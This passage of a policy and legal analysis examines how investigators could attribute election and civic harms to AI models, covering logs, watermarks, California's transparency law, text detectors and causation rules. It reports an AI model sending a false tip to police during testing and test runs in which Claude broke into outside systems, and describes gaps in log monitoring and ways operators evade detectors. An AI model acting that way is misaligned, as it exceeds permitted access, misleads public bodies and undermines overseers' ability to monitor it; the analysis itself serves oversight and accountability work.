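Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

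The model was easy to identify because Anthropic was running it, with no customer or other company in between. The police could not have identified it themselves, because the tip was about 30 words long and could have come from anyone.

An AI model gave a public body false information, but nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, so the incident fell far short of the casualty-and-dollar test. It would not meet the illustrative clause in the previous section either, because no institution failed to do its job. Even if a legislature removed the severity test, Anthropic would still have to check whether Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, exceeds the threshold for a frontier model.

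Shorter reporting deadlines would not have prevented most of the delay, because the deadlines in both laws start only once a developer knows about an incident or has good reason to suspect it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. If the tip had been reportable, nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but probably not New York's 72-hour one. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 72 days. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior.

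### What logs can miss

A developer can have the relevant log and still not find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

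Anthropic published that result 19 days before it found the Philadelphia tip. The two findings are consistent, since *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the later cases as much less severe. But they show that a search can miss behavior it was not designed to find. A county with a suspicious letter could make the search easier by giving the developer the letter's exact wording and date, though this would help less if someone had edited the letter.

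Outsiders also have to trust whoever kept the log. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which studies harm caused by groups of AI agents, warns that "the record is produced by the suspects". Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a log's entries, but not that the log recorded everything. The paper proposes a separate recorder that adds a numbered entry whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool or messages another agent. If entry 43 followed entry 41, investigators would know that one was missing. However, the recorder misses actions outside the channels it monitors, and when several companies' agents work together, each company may have only part of the record.

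A log identifies an account, which may not belong to the person using it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an attacker who spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim.

If someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no log of its use. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen banned users switch to open-source models, and that Mali's government ended up running a surveillance platform locally with other companies' models. Strict monitoring can therefore push the users a developer most wants to watch toward models that nobody monitors.

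### Watermarks and signed metadata

A generated picture or recording can carry information about its origin in its metadata, which is data stored alongside it, such as the time it was created. A company can sign the metadata with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the metadata came from that company and that nobody has changed it. A valid signature is strong evidence of which system produced the file. But a screenshot of the picture is a new file without the signature, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a particular system produced the picture.

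A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels or sound. It can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it.

Text can carry a watermark too. In one method, the model slightly favors words from a secret list that keeps changing, and a detector counts how many of a document's words were on the list. Short text is hard to attribute this way, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the words in human writing would be on the list by chance, compared with 65 percent in marked text. A marked letter of 200 words would contain about 130 listed words, and fewer than one human letter in 50,000 would contain at least that many. A marked message of 20 words would contain about 13, but about one human message in eight would contain at least that many. Rewriting the letter in different words would also remove most of the pattern.

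### California's AI Transparency Act

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, requires companies to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their AI systems generate. Where feasible, the disclosure must give the company's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible.

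The requirement does not cover text, even though the law's definition of generative AI includes systems that generate text. Of the six test cases, it would help most with the riot, which began with an AI-made video. It would also apply to the cloned voice in the wrong-date case, but most voters who answered the phone would have no recording to check. The requirement would not help identify the model behind the court motions, the letters from invented constituents or the break-in to the voter roll.

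The law took effect on August 2, 2026, after legislators postponed it by seven months. An amendment, SB 1000, changed it on September 30, with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment:

- removed a threshold that had limited the law to systems with more than a million monthly users;
- kept the hidden disclosure but dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label;
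- required the disclosure to show whether the system created the content or only altered it, which separates an invented scene from a real photograph that someone has edited with AI.

As of December 2026, companies must therefore include the hidden disclosure and offer a free tool for checking it. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for this kind of information, show it to users and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly removing it. Websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly include ones that leave out the disclosure, although people can keep using copies they already have.

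*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, says that people will often be able to find out who created a piece of content. But the disclosure identifies a system rather than its user, and the checking tools generally may not reveal personal information without consent. To get the user's name, an investigator would have to take the unique identifier to the company, and the identifier would help only if the company had kept a log linking it to the user.

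### Statistical traces in text

If a letter is unmarked, investigators can only study its style. Detectors compare features such as word choice, grammar and sentence length with those of known human and AI writing. They give a probability that AI wrote the text, and some also estimate which model wrote it.

*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews this research and finds serious limits. Detectors wrongly flag the writing of many non-native English speakers as AI-generated, and replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet can fool them. Deliberate evasion is already common. The operators in Anthropic's September report asked Claude to remove the marks of automated writing, and some kept lists of words it must not use.

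In Shah and Levy's study of court complaints, the detector flagged one of 800 complaints from before AI use was common. This suggests that it wrongly flags about 0.1 percent of human complaints, though one error in 800 is also consistent with a rate several times higher. The study can't show how many AI-written complaints the detector missed, because nobody knows which of the later complaints AI wrote. Complaints are also much longer than most public comments, so the detector's error rate on comments may be different.

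Even a good detector can wrongly flag many people's writing as AI-written if most of the writers are human. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments, and its detector catches 90 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones. The table shows how the results change with the share of comments written by AI.

| AI-written comments | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
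|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 17% |
| 40,000 | 36,000 | 600 | 2% |

In the first row, people wrote more than half of the flagged comments themselves. If the detector wrongly flagged only one human comment in 800, as in the study of complaints, that row would have about 124 false flags, or 12 percent of all flags.

An average error rate can also hide unfairness. If 10,000 of the human comments in the second row came from people who learned English as adults, and the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of those, false flags would rise from 950 to 1,850. More than half would fall on that group, although it wrote only about a tenth of the human comments.

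The agency should therefore not reject a comment because of a flag, especially as real residents may use AI to write. It could still use the detector to estimate how many comments AI wrote. In the second row, the detector flags 5.45 percent of all comments. Subtracting the 1 percent false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two assumed rates gives the true share:

(5.45% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 5%

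The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumed error rates, which the agency would need to test on comments like the ones it received.

Identifying the particular model is harder. Mikros describes one system that could tell apart closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97 percent accuracy. But it analyzed computer programs rather than letters, and it chose among models its makers had already studied. An agency would not know in advance which models might have written the comments it received, and a person may have edited them.

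These uncertainties would matter in court because federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. A detector's result might justify asking a developer to search its logs, but on its own it would be weak proof that a particular company's model wrote a letter.

### Evidence from the people who used the model

Investigators can also get evidence from whoever ran the operation, through a search warrant or a leak. A seized computer might contain saved prompts, drafts, bills from an AI company, or software that shows which model it called. Saved prompts found with drafts that match the published letters can be as convincing as a developer's log. These files may be the only such record if the operator used a downloaded model.

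If the computer contains the model, investigators can calculate a hash, a short code derived from the entire file. If it matches the hash of a published model, the two files are almost certainly identical. If the hashes differ, experts would have to compare the weights to see whether one model came from the other, because changing even one number in the file changes the hash. Finding a model on a computer also doesn't prove that it wrote the letters.

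Running the saved prompts again may not show whether a particular model wrote a text, because models usually choose words partly at random. A private copy of the model can sometimes reproduce the text exactly if the operator saved all the settings. A model that runs on a company's servers may have changed since it produced the text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that developers can update models without announcing it, and that outsiders have no established way to verify which version was running on a given day. They advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, such as the text in a running model's memory.

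The operator may also be wrong about which model it used. Anthropic found resellers who advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. A lobbying firm could have a receipt for Claude and employees who believed they had used it, even though another company's model wrote every letter.

### What developers' threat reports show

Much of the public evidence from developers' logs comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse that they have found and stopped. Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations, including three that show how political groups and their contractors use AI:

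- **Malaysia.** Someone used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used data on millions of voters to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic linked it to a technology company in Istanbul.
- **Invented news sites.** A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.
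- **Moldova.** A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles. He or she also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

These cases are good evidence that political operators use AI for more than writing posts. The Malaysian group used Claude to help build the software that ran its fake accounts. In Moldova, Claude was one tool in a professional newsroom, and Anthropic could not tell what share of the Russian outlets' output involved it.

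Most of the influence operations attracted little attention from real people. Anthropic rated the first two in category two of a six-category scale of reach, meaning it had no evidence that the material had spread beyond the operators' own accounts and websites. OpenAI reported that a Russia-linked campaign with an elaborate website also seemed to have reached relatively small audiences. The operations with the widest real audiences used state radio and television. But developers usually cannot measure reach from their own logs, and reach alone does not show whether an operation changed any opinions or votes.

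OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a developer usually sees only part of an operation. The requests it does see can also be ambiguous. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), translating a text or building a website can be ordinary work or part of an abusive scheme, depending on the context.

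The companies that publish these reports have an interest in how they look. WDBO, a Florida news outlet, noted that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. Reporting many operations that it disrupted makes a company look vigilant, and finding that few people saw the material makes its product look less dangerous. But with each case, the company also admits that someone misused its product.

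Outsiders can check some of the claims. Anthropic published lists of the fake sites and accounts, and it first identified an operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from independent investigators. But outsiders cannot read the logs that connect those sites to Claude. The reports are fairly good evidence that particular operations used particular models. They cannot show how common such operations are, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases rather than a random sample. They also cannot show which company's models people misuse most, because a company that searches harder will find more misuse.

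### Whose model is it?

Naming a model may not settle which company is responsible for it. If investigators learn that "Claude" or "GPT" gave voters a false election date, they may still need to know which version it was, whether someone had modified it, and which product it was part of.

The version matters because developers assess and describe particular releases. If a company tested a model in June and updated it before it misled voters in October, the June results may not apply to the updated version. Some versions never reach the public. The fourth break-in that Anthropic found involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which may have behaved differently from the version Anthropic later released.

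A fine-tuned copy is a model that someone has trained further, often for a narrow purpose. A political consultant could download a model and train it to imitate election officials, perhaps removing its safeguards. The original developer did most of the training, but the consultant's changes made the model imitate officials. The consultant probably would not become a frontier developer, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the laws' threshold. The original developer might still have to consider this kind of misuse in its risk assessment, since the laws' definition of deployment includes giving other people a model to modify.

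California's transparency law divides responsibility for modified copies between developers and licensees. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer meets the law's requirements, the developer has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The developer has no duty to look for such changes. This process works when the licensee is a business with a contract, but not when an anonymous person has downloaded the model.

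A product can fail even if the model inside it works properly. Suppose a company sells counties a chatbot that answers voters' questions by having another company's model read the county's web pages. If one page still shows the date of the last election, the model may accurately repeat that date. The chatbot's maker has the records that would reveal the outdated page, but the model's developer may see only a request containing the wrong date. The chatbot may also send different questions to different companies' models, so two voters who use it on the same day may get answers from different ones.

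## Proving that a model made the difference

After investigators identify the model that wrote a false notice and the company responsible for it, they still have to show that the notice did any harm. Causal attribution means showing that a model's output or action made a difference, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

### Three tests of causation

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a candidate loses by 400 votes after a false notice keeps 1,000 of her supporters at home. Without the notice she would have won by 600, so it caused her defeat. If she loses by the same 400 votes but the notice kept only 300 supporters at home, she would still have lost by 100 without it. The notice is then a but-for cause of the 300 lost votes but not of her defeat,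 so whether it meets the test depends on which of the two counts as the harm.

The but-for test fails when a harm has several causes and each is sufficient on its own. Suppose two groups use different models to send the same false notice to the same 1,000 voters at the same moment, and either notice would have kept them at home. If one notice had not been sent, the other would still have kept them at home, so under the but-for test neither caused the harm. Under *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard civil jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, the but-for test does not apply to independent causes that operate together when each is enough to produce the harm.

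The same exception can cover causes that are sufficient only in combination. Suppose three groups send notices that each keep 200 different supporters at home, and the candidate loses by 300. If one group had not sent its notice, she would still have lost by 100. If only one group had sent its notice, she would have won by 100. Any two notices were enough to defeat her, so no single notice was necessary or sufficient. A California appeals court applied the exception to such a combination in a case about carcinogens in cigarettes.

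Timing can matter too. Suppose a false notice on Monday convinces a voter to stay home, and a second one arrives on Tuesday that would have had the same effect. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example of this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Under the definition the paper adopts, one may hold other facts as they really were, including the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, Monday's notice caused the voter to stay home.

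Material contribution is a looser test. The conduct must play a real part in the harm, but it can be one of several causes. In the example with three groups, each notice accounts for 200 of the 600 lost votes, which most people would call material. A notice that kept only two people at home would probably not qualify.

### What "materially contribute" would demand

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the phrase "materially contribute" without defining it. No court appears to have interpreted the phrase in either law, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

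A California judge might start from the state's usual test for injuries, which asks whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The Judicial Council of California quotes a decision under which even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is enough. But conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, unless the exception for multiple causes that were each sufficient applies.

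The word "materially" could set a higher standard. SB 53's whistleblower protections use the phrase "contributing factor" instead. Once an employee proves that much, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The definition of catastrophic risk adds "materially" and does not shift the burden of proof, so legislators may have wanted a stronger link. On the other hand, the vetoed SB 1047 referred to "causing or materially enabling" harm, according to the *Guide to SB 1047*. Unlike "contribute", "enabling" suggests that the user could not have caused the harm without the model.

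Both laws also require the contribution to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. A company could therefore admit that its model wrote a false notice but argue that releasing the model changed nothing, because the user would have used a different one.

The developer could also blame the user. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a third party's later misconduct relieves a defendant of responsibility only if, among other conditions, a reasonable person would find that misconduct highly unusual or extraordinary. A company that regularly publishes reports on political misuse of its models would struggle to call another case extraordinary. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly allows large developers to argue that another person, entity or factor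 was responsible. The act also creates no right for private parties to sue.

A court would probably reach these questions indirectly, because the penalties in both laws are for failures to publish, report or follow a framework. For example, the attorney general might claim that a company failed to report a catastrophe, and the company might reply that its model did not materially contribute to it.

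### Where the evidence ends

To connect a model with harm to an institution, investigators have to prove a chain of four links:

1. **Output:** the model produced the text or recording, or took the action.
2. **Exposure:** it reached a voter, a judge, a legislator or an official system.
3. **Changed belief or action:** someone thought or did something different because of it.
4. **Changed result:** the institution's decision or performance was different as a consequence.

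In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. If each of the four links has an 80 percent chance of being true, provided the earlier ones are, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, which is not enough. If a log proves the first link, the chance rises to 51 percent, just above the threshold. Juries do not calculate this way, but the arithmetic shows how a case can be weak even when each step is fairly likely.

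A ruling that relied on an invented citation is the easiest to trace, because most of the steps are documented. In the Georgia divorce case, investigators could follow the fictitious cases from the lawyer's filing into the order that the appeals court canceled, but AI's role in inventing them was only suspected. Canceling the order showed that the ruling was defective, but a new hearing based on real law could still go against the wife.

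Proving that AI-written motions clogged a court is harder. Clerks can count the motions and the missed deadlines, but a vacant judgeship or a rise in evictions could also have caused the delay. Investigators would need to compare the court with similar ones that received fewer AI-written motions.

In an election, the evidence depends on what the model did. If an agent alters a voter roll, officials may have records of the people they turned away. If a model makes false telephone calls, investigators can compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who got no call. Suppose that in the wrong-date case, 53 percent of the 200,000 people called voted, compared with 55 percent of the others. The difference suggests that the calls kept about 4,000 people from voting. But 94,000 of the people called did not vote, and about 90,000 of them would have stayed home anyway.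 Without other evidence, the chance that the call stopped any particular nonvoter is about 4 percent. The state could prove harm to the group even though almost none of its members could prove an individual claim from the turnout figures. To show that the calls changed the winner, the state would also have to estimate how the missing 4,000 would have voted.

When a chatbot argues for a candidate, the evidence usually ends at exposure, because the ballot is secret.

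A legislator's office can usually produce the fake constituent letters and show that staff read them, but it is harder to prove that the letters changed her vote. She may also have heard from donors, party leaders and real constituents, and she may not know which of them persuaded her. A speech in which she cited the letters before anyone exposed them would be better evidence than her memory afterwards. Many state constitutions also limit courts' power to question legislators about their votes.

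Every link between a model and a national fall in trust is hard to prove. There is no single output to trace the fall to, nobody has a full record of who saw what, and there may be no comparable group that the material did not reach. If the vote counts stay accurate and officials certify them on time, there is also no changed result.

### Compared with what?

Even with perfect records, the size of a model's effect depends on what the person would have used instead. Suppose a campaign worker uses a new model to write personalized false notices, which keep 4,000 of the opposing candidate's supporters at home, and the candidate loses by 1,200 votes. The table gives invented estimates of what would have happened if the worker had used something else.

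| Alternative | Lost votes with the alternative | Votes lost because of the new model | Result with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI; the worker writes alone | 500 | 3,500 | She wins by 2,300 |
| Paid human writers | 2,500 | 1,500 | She wins by 300 |
| An older model | 3,200 | 800 | She loses by 400 |
| A rival company's model | 3,900 | 100 | She loses by 1,100 |

The new model decided the election if the alternative was human work, but not if it was another model. The right comparison depends on its purpose. A court judging the worker would compare the notices with no notices at all, which makes him responsible for all 4,000 lost votes. A legislature studying AI as a technology would compare the new model with no AI or with human writers. Comparing the new model with a rival's shows what one company could have prevented by withholding its own.

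The present laws settle only part of this question. They exclude model output that contains information people could find publicly elsewhere, but another foundation model does not count as a source. Developers' policies also vary. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities specifies a comparison "without generative AI", while OpenAI's thresholds specify none. Under its framework, however, OpenAI considers other developers' behavior when assessing risk.

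The comparison with a rival weakens a claim against any one developer. If three companies offer equally good models, removing one model changes almost nothing, and each company can argue that the other two models would have allowed much the same harm. Yet removing all three would have saved 3,500 votes. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for a deliberate version of this, in which an act is spread across interchangeable AI agents until none of them is a but-for cause.

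One good reply to this defense is that the rival's model, like Billy's rock, might have done the same harm but did not. Under the definition that Woydt and colleagues adopt, the model that wrote the notices could still be an actual cause. A court applying the plain but-for test might disagree.

The other reply is that the existence of a rival's model does not prove that the worker would have used it, or that it would have helped him. If investigators have his prompts, they can try them on the rival's model and on older models. A model that refuses nine times out of ten is a poor substitute, unless the worker was willing to keep trying.

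### Three models in one campaign

Suppose a group uses three companies' models to write false polling-place notices. Model A writes 50 percent of them, model B 30 percent and model C 20 percent. The notices keep 2,000 supporters of one candidate from voting, and she loses by 900 votes. If all the notices were equally effective, A's prevented 1,000 votes for her, B's 600 and C's 400.

A court orders a new election, which costs the county $2 million. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would let the county recover that money from the developers, but suppose another law did.

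**But-for rule.** Without A's notices, the candidate would have won by 100 votes. Without B's she would have lost by 300, and without C's by 500. Only A's notices are a but-for cause of the result, so A's developer might owe the full $2 million. If the notices had kept the same 2,000 people at home but she had lost by 1,100 votes, she would still have lost by 100 without A's, and none of the three would have been a but-for cause. A court might then apply the exception for several sufficient causes, since A's notices alone, or B's and C's together, would have been enough to defeat her. Each developer could be liable for the whole cost, because under the notes in the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), people who contribute to an indivisible harm can each owe the full amount. The county could still collect only $2 million in total.

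Under a proportional rule, each developer pays according to its model's share of the notices: $1 million for A, $600,000 for B and $400,000 for C. Small changes in the margin no longer matter, but the court needs to know which model wrote each notice.

**Market-share rule.** The Supreme Court of California created this rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for cases in which nobody can identify whose product caused the harm. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumor because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and a generation later she could not discover whose product her mother had taken. The court let her case proceed if she sued the makers of a "substantial percentage" of the supply. Each would pay a part of the judgment equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the DES her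 mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

Now suppose the group's records are gone, so nobody can tell which models wrote the notices. A has 60 percent of the relevant market, B has 10 percent, C has 5 percent, and companies outside the lawsuit have the rest. The table compares the three rules.

| Model | Share of notices | But-for rule | Proportional rule | Share of market | Market-share rule |
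|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 60% | $1,200,000 |
| B | 30% | $0 | $600,000 | 10% | $200,000 |
| C | 20% | $0 | $400,000 | 5% | $100,000 |
| Total | 100% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 75% | $1,500,000 |

Under the market-share rule, the county bears the remaining $500,000. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California refused to make each DES maker liable for the whole judgment or to increase the makers' shares to cover absent companies.

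*Sindell*'s market-share rule fits AI badly. The DES makers all used the same formula, but AI models differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do. A developer with strong safeguards could end up paying for harm that only its careless rivals' models would have helped to cause. Market share is also hard to define when people can download a model for free and run it privately. Finally, the rule is fairest over many cases, where errors balance out and a company's total payments should roughly match the harm its product did, but spoiled elections are too rare for that to happen.

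The dissenting judges in *Sindell* objected that a company might have to pay even if it very probably played no part in the injury. On these figures, C's developer would pay even though there is only a 5 percent chance that its model wrote any given notice. Under *Brown*, a claimant who relies on market share also cannot sue for fraud, because fraud depends on what each company knew or intended.

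*Sindell* relaxed only the requirement to prove which company made the drug, and a claimant still had to prove that DES had injured her. In an election case, the rule could make up for missing evidence of which model wrote the notices, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the notices kept someone from voting.

Apportionment becomes much easier if the law defines the harm as lost votes instead of a changed winner. Each model is then a but-for cause of its own share of the lost votes, unless the group would have switched to another model. The law would still have to specify whether to add these shares together. The illustrative clause sets a minimum of 1,000 lost votes, and B's 600 and C's 400 would each fall below it if counted separately. But the clause counts the event as a whole, so all three models could have materially contributed to the loss of 2,000 votes.

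### Forecasting a risk needs different evidence

These tests all concern harm that has already happened. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require large developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. A similar duty for elections could rest on evidence that a new model makes an attack more likely to succeed, and would not require proof that AI had changed a past result.

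A developer can measure some of this in a test. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Suppose an attacker has to enter an election office's network, reach the voter database, and change it without detection. If the chances are 50, 20 and 50 percent, the whole attack has a 5 percent chance of success. A model that raises the middle figure to 60 percent triples that chance to 15 percent. Tests on a copy of the system could reveal such an increase, although a copy may be easier to attack than a working office with alert staff.

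A risk can be real even if every lawsuit about it would fail. Suppose 10 attacks on voter rolls would succeed each year without a certain model, and 15 succeed with it. The attackers use the model in all 15, and nobody can tell which 10 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that any particular attack needed the model to succeed is 5 in 15, or about 33 percent. Every county that sued under the but-for test would lose, because the attack on it would probably have succeeded without the model. Yet the model would add five successful attacks every year. Weak proof in single cases therefore does not settle whether a duty to assess the risk is justified.

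It also does not justify the duty, which needs separate evidence. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cyber model as illustrative, and invented figures for elections would be no better as evidence. If careful tests found that a new model gave an attacker no more help than existing tools, the developer would have little reason to forecast added harm. A forecast of more successful attacks would also deserve less weight if election offices kept good records for years and found no increase.

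Some liability rules already accept proof that a defendant contributed to a risk. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), a claimant can use expert testimony that exposure to a defendant's asbestos was a substantial factor contributing to the risk of cancer. Courts adopted this approach because medicine cannot identify whose fibers caused the disease. The secret ballot creates a similar obstacle in elections, but a legislature, rather than the courts, would probably have to extend the approach to them. Sardianos and colleagues note that the European Union proposed another way to help claimants, a presumption of causation that defendants could rebut, but withdrew the proposal.

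Forecasts also depend on what the new model is compared with. If every developer measures its new model only against its rivals' latest ones, each release may seem to add little danger, even if models become far more dangerous over several years. For example, if each of ten successive models raises an attack's chance of success by two percentage points, no single release looks important, but the chance rises by 20 points in total. A state could make the total increase visible by requiring developers to report how each new model compares with both the best model already available and the tools people had in a fixed year.
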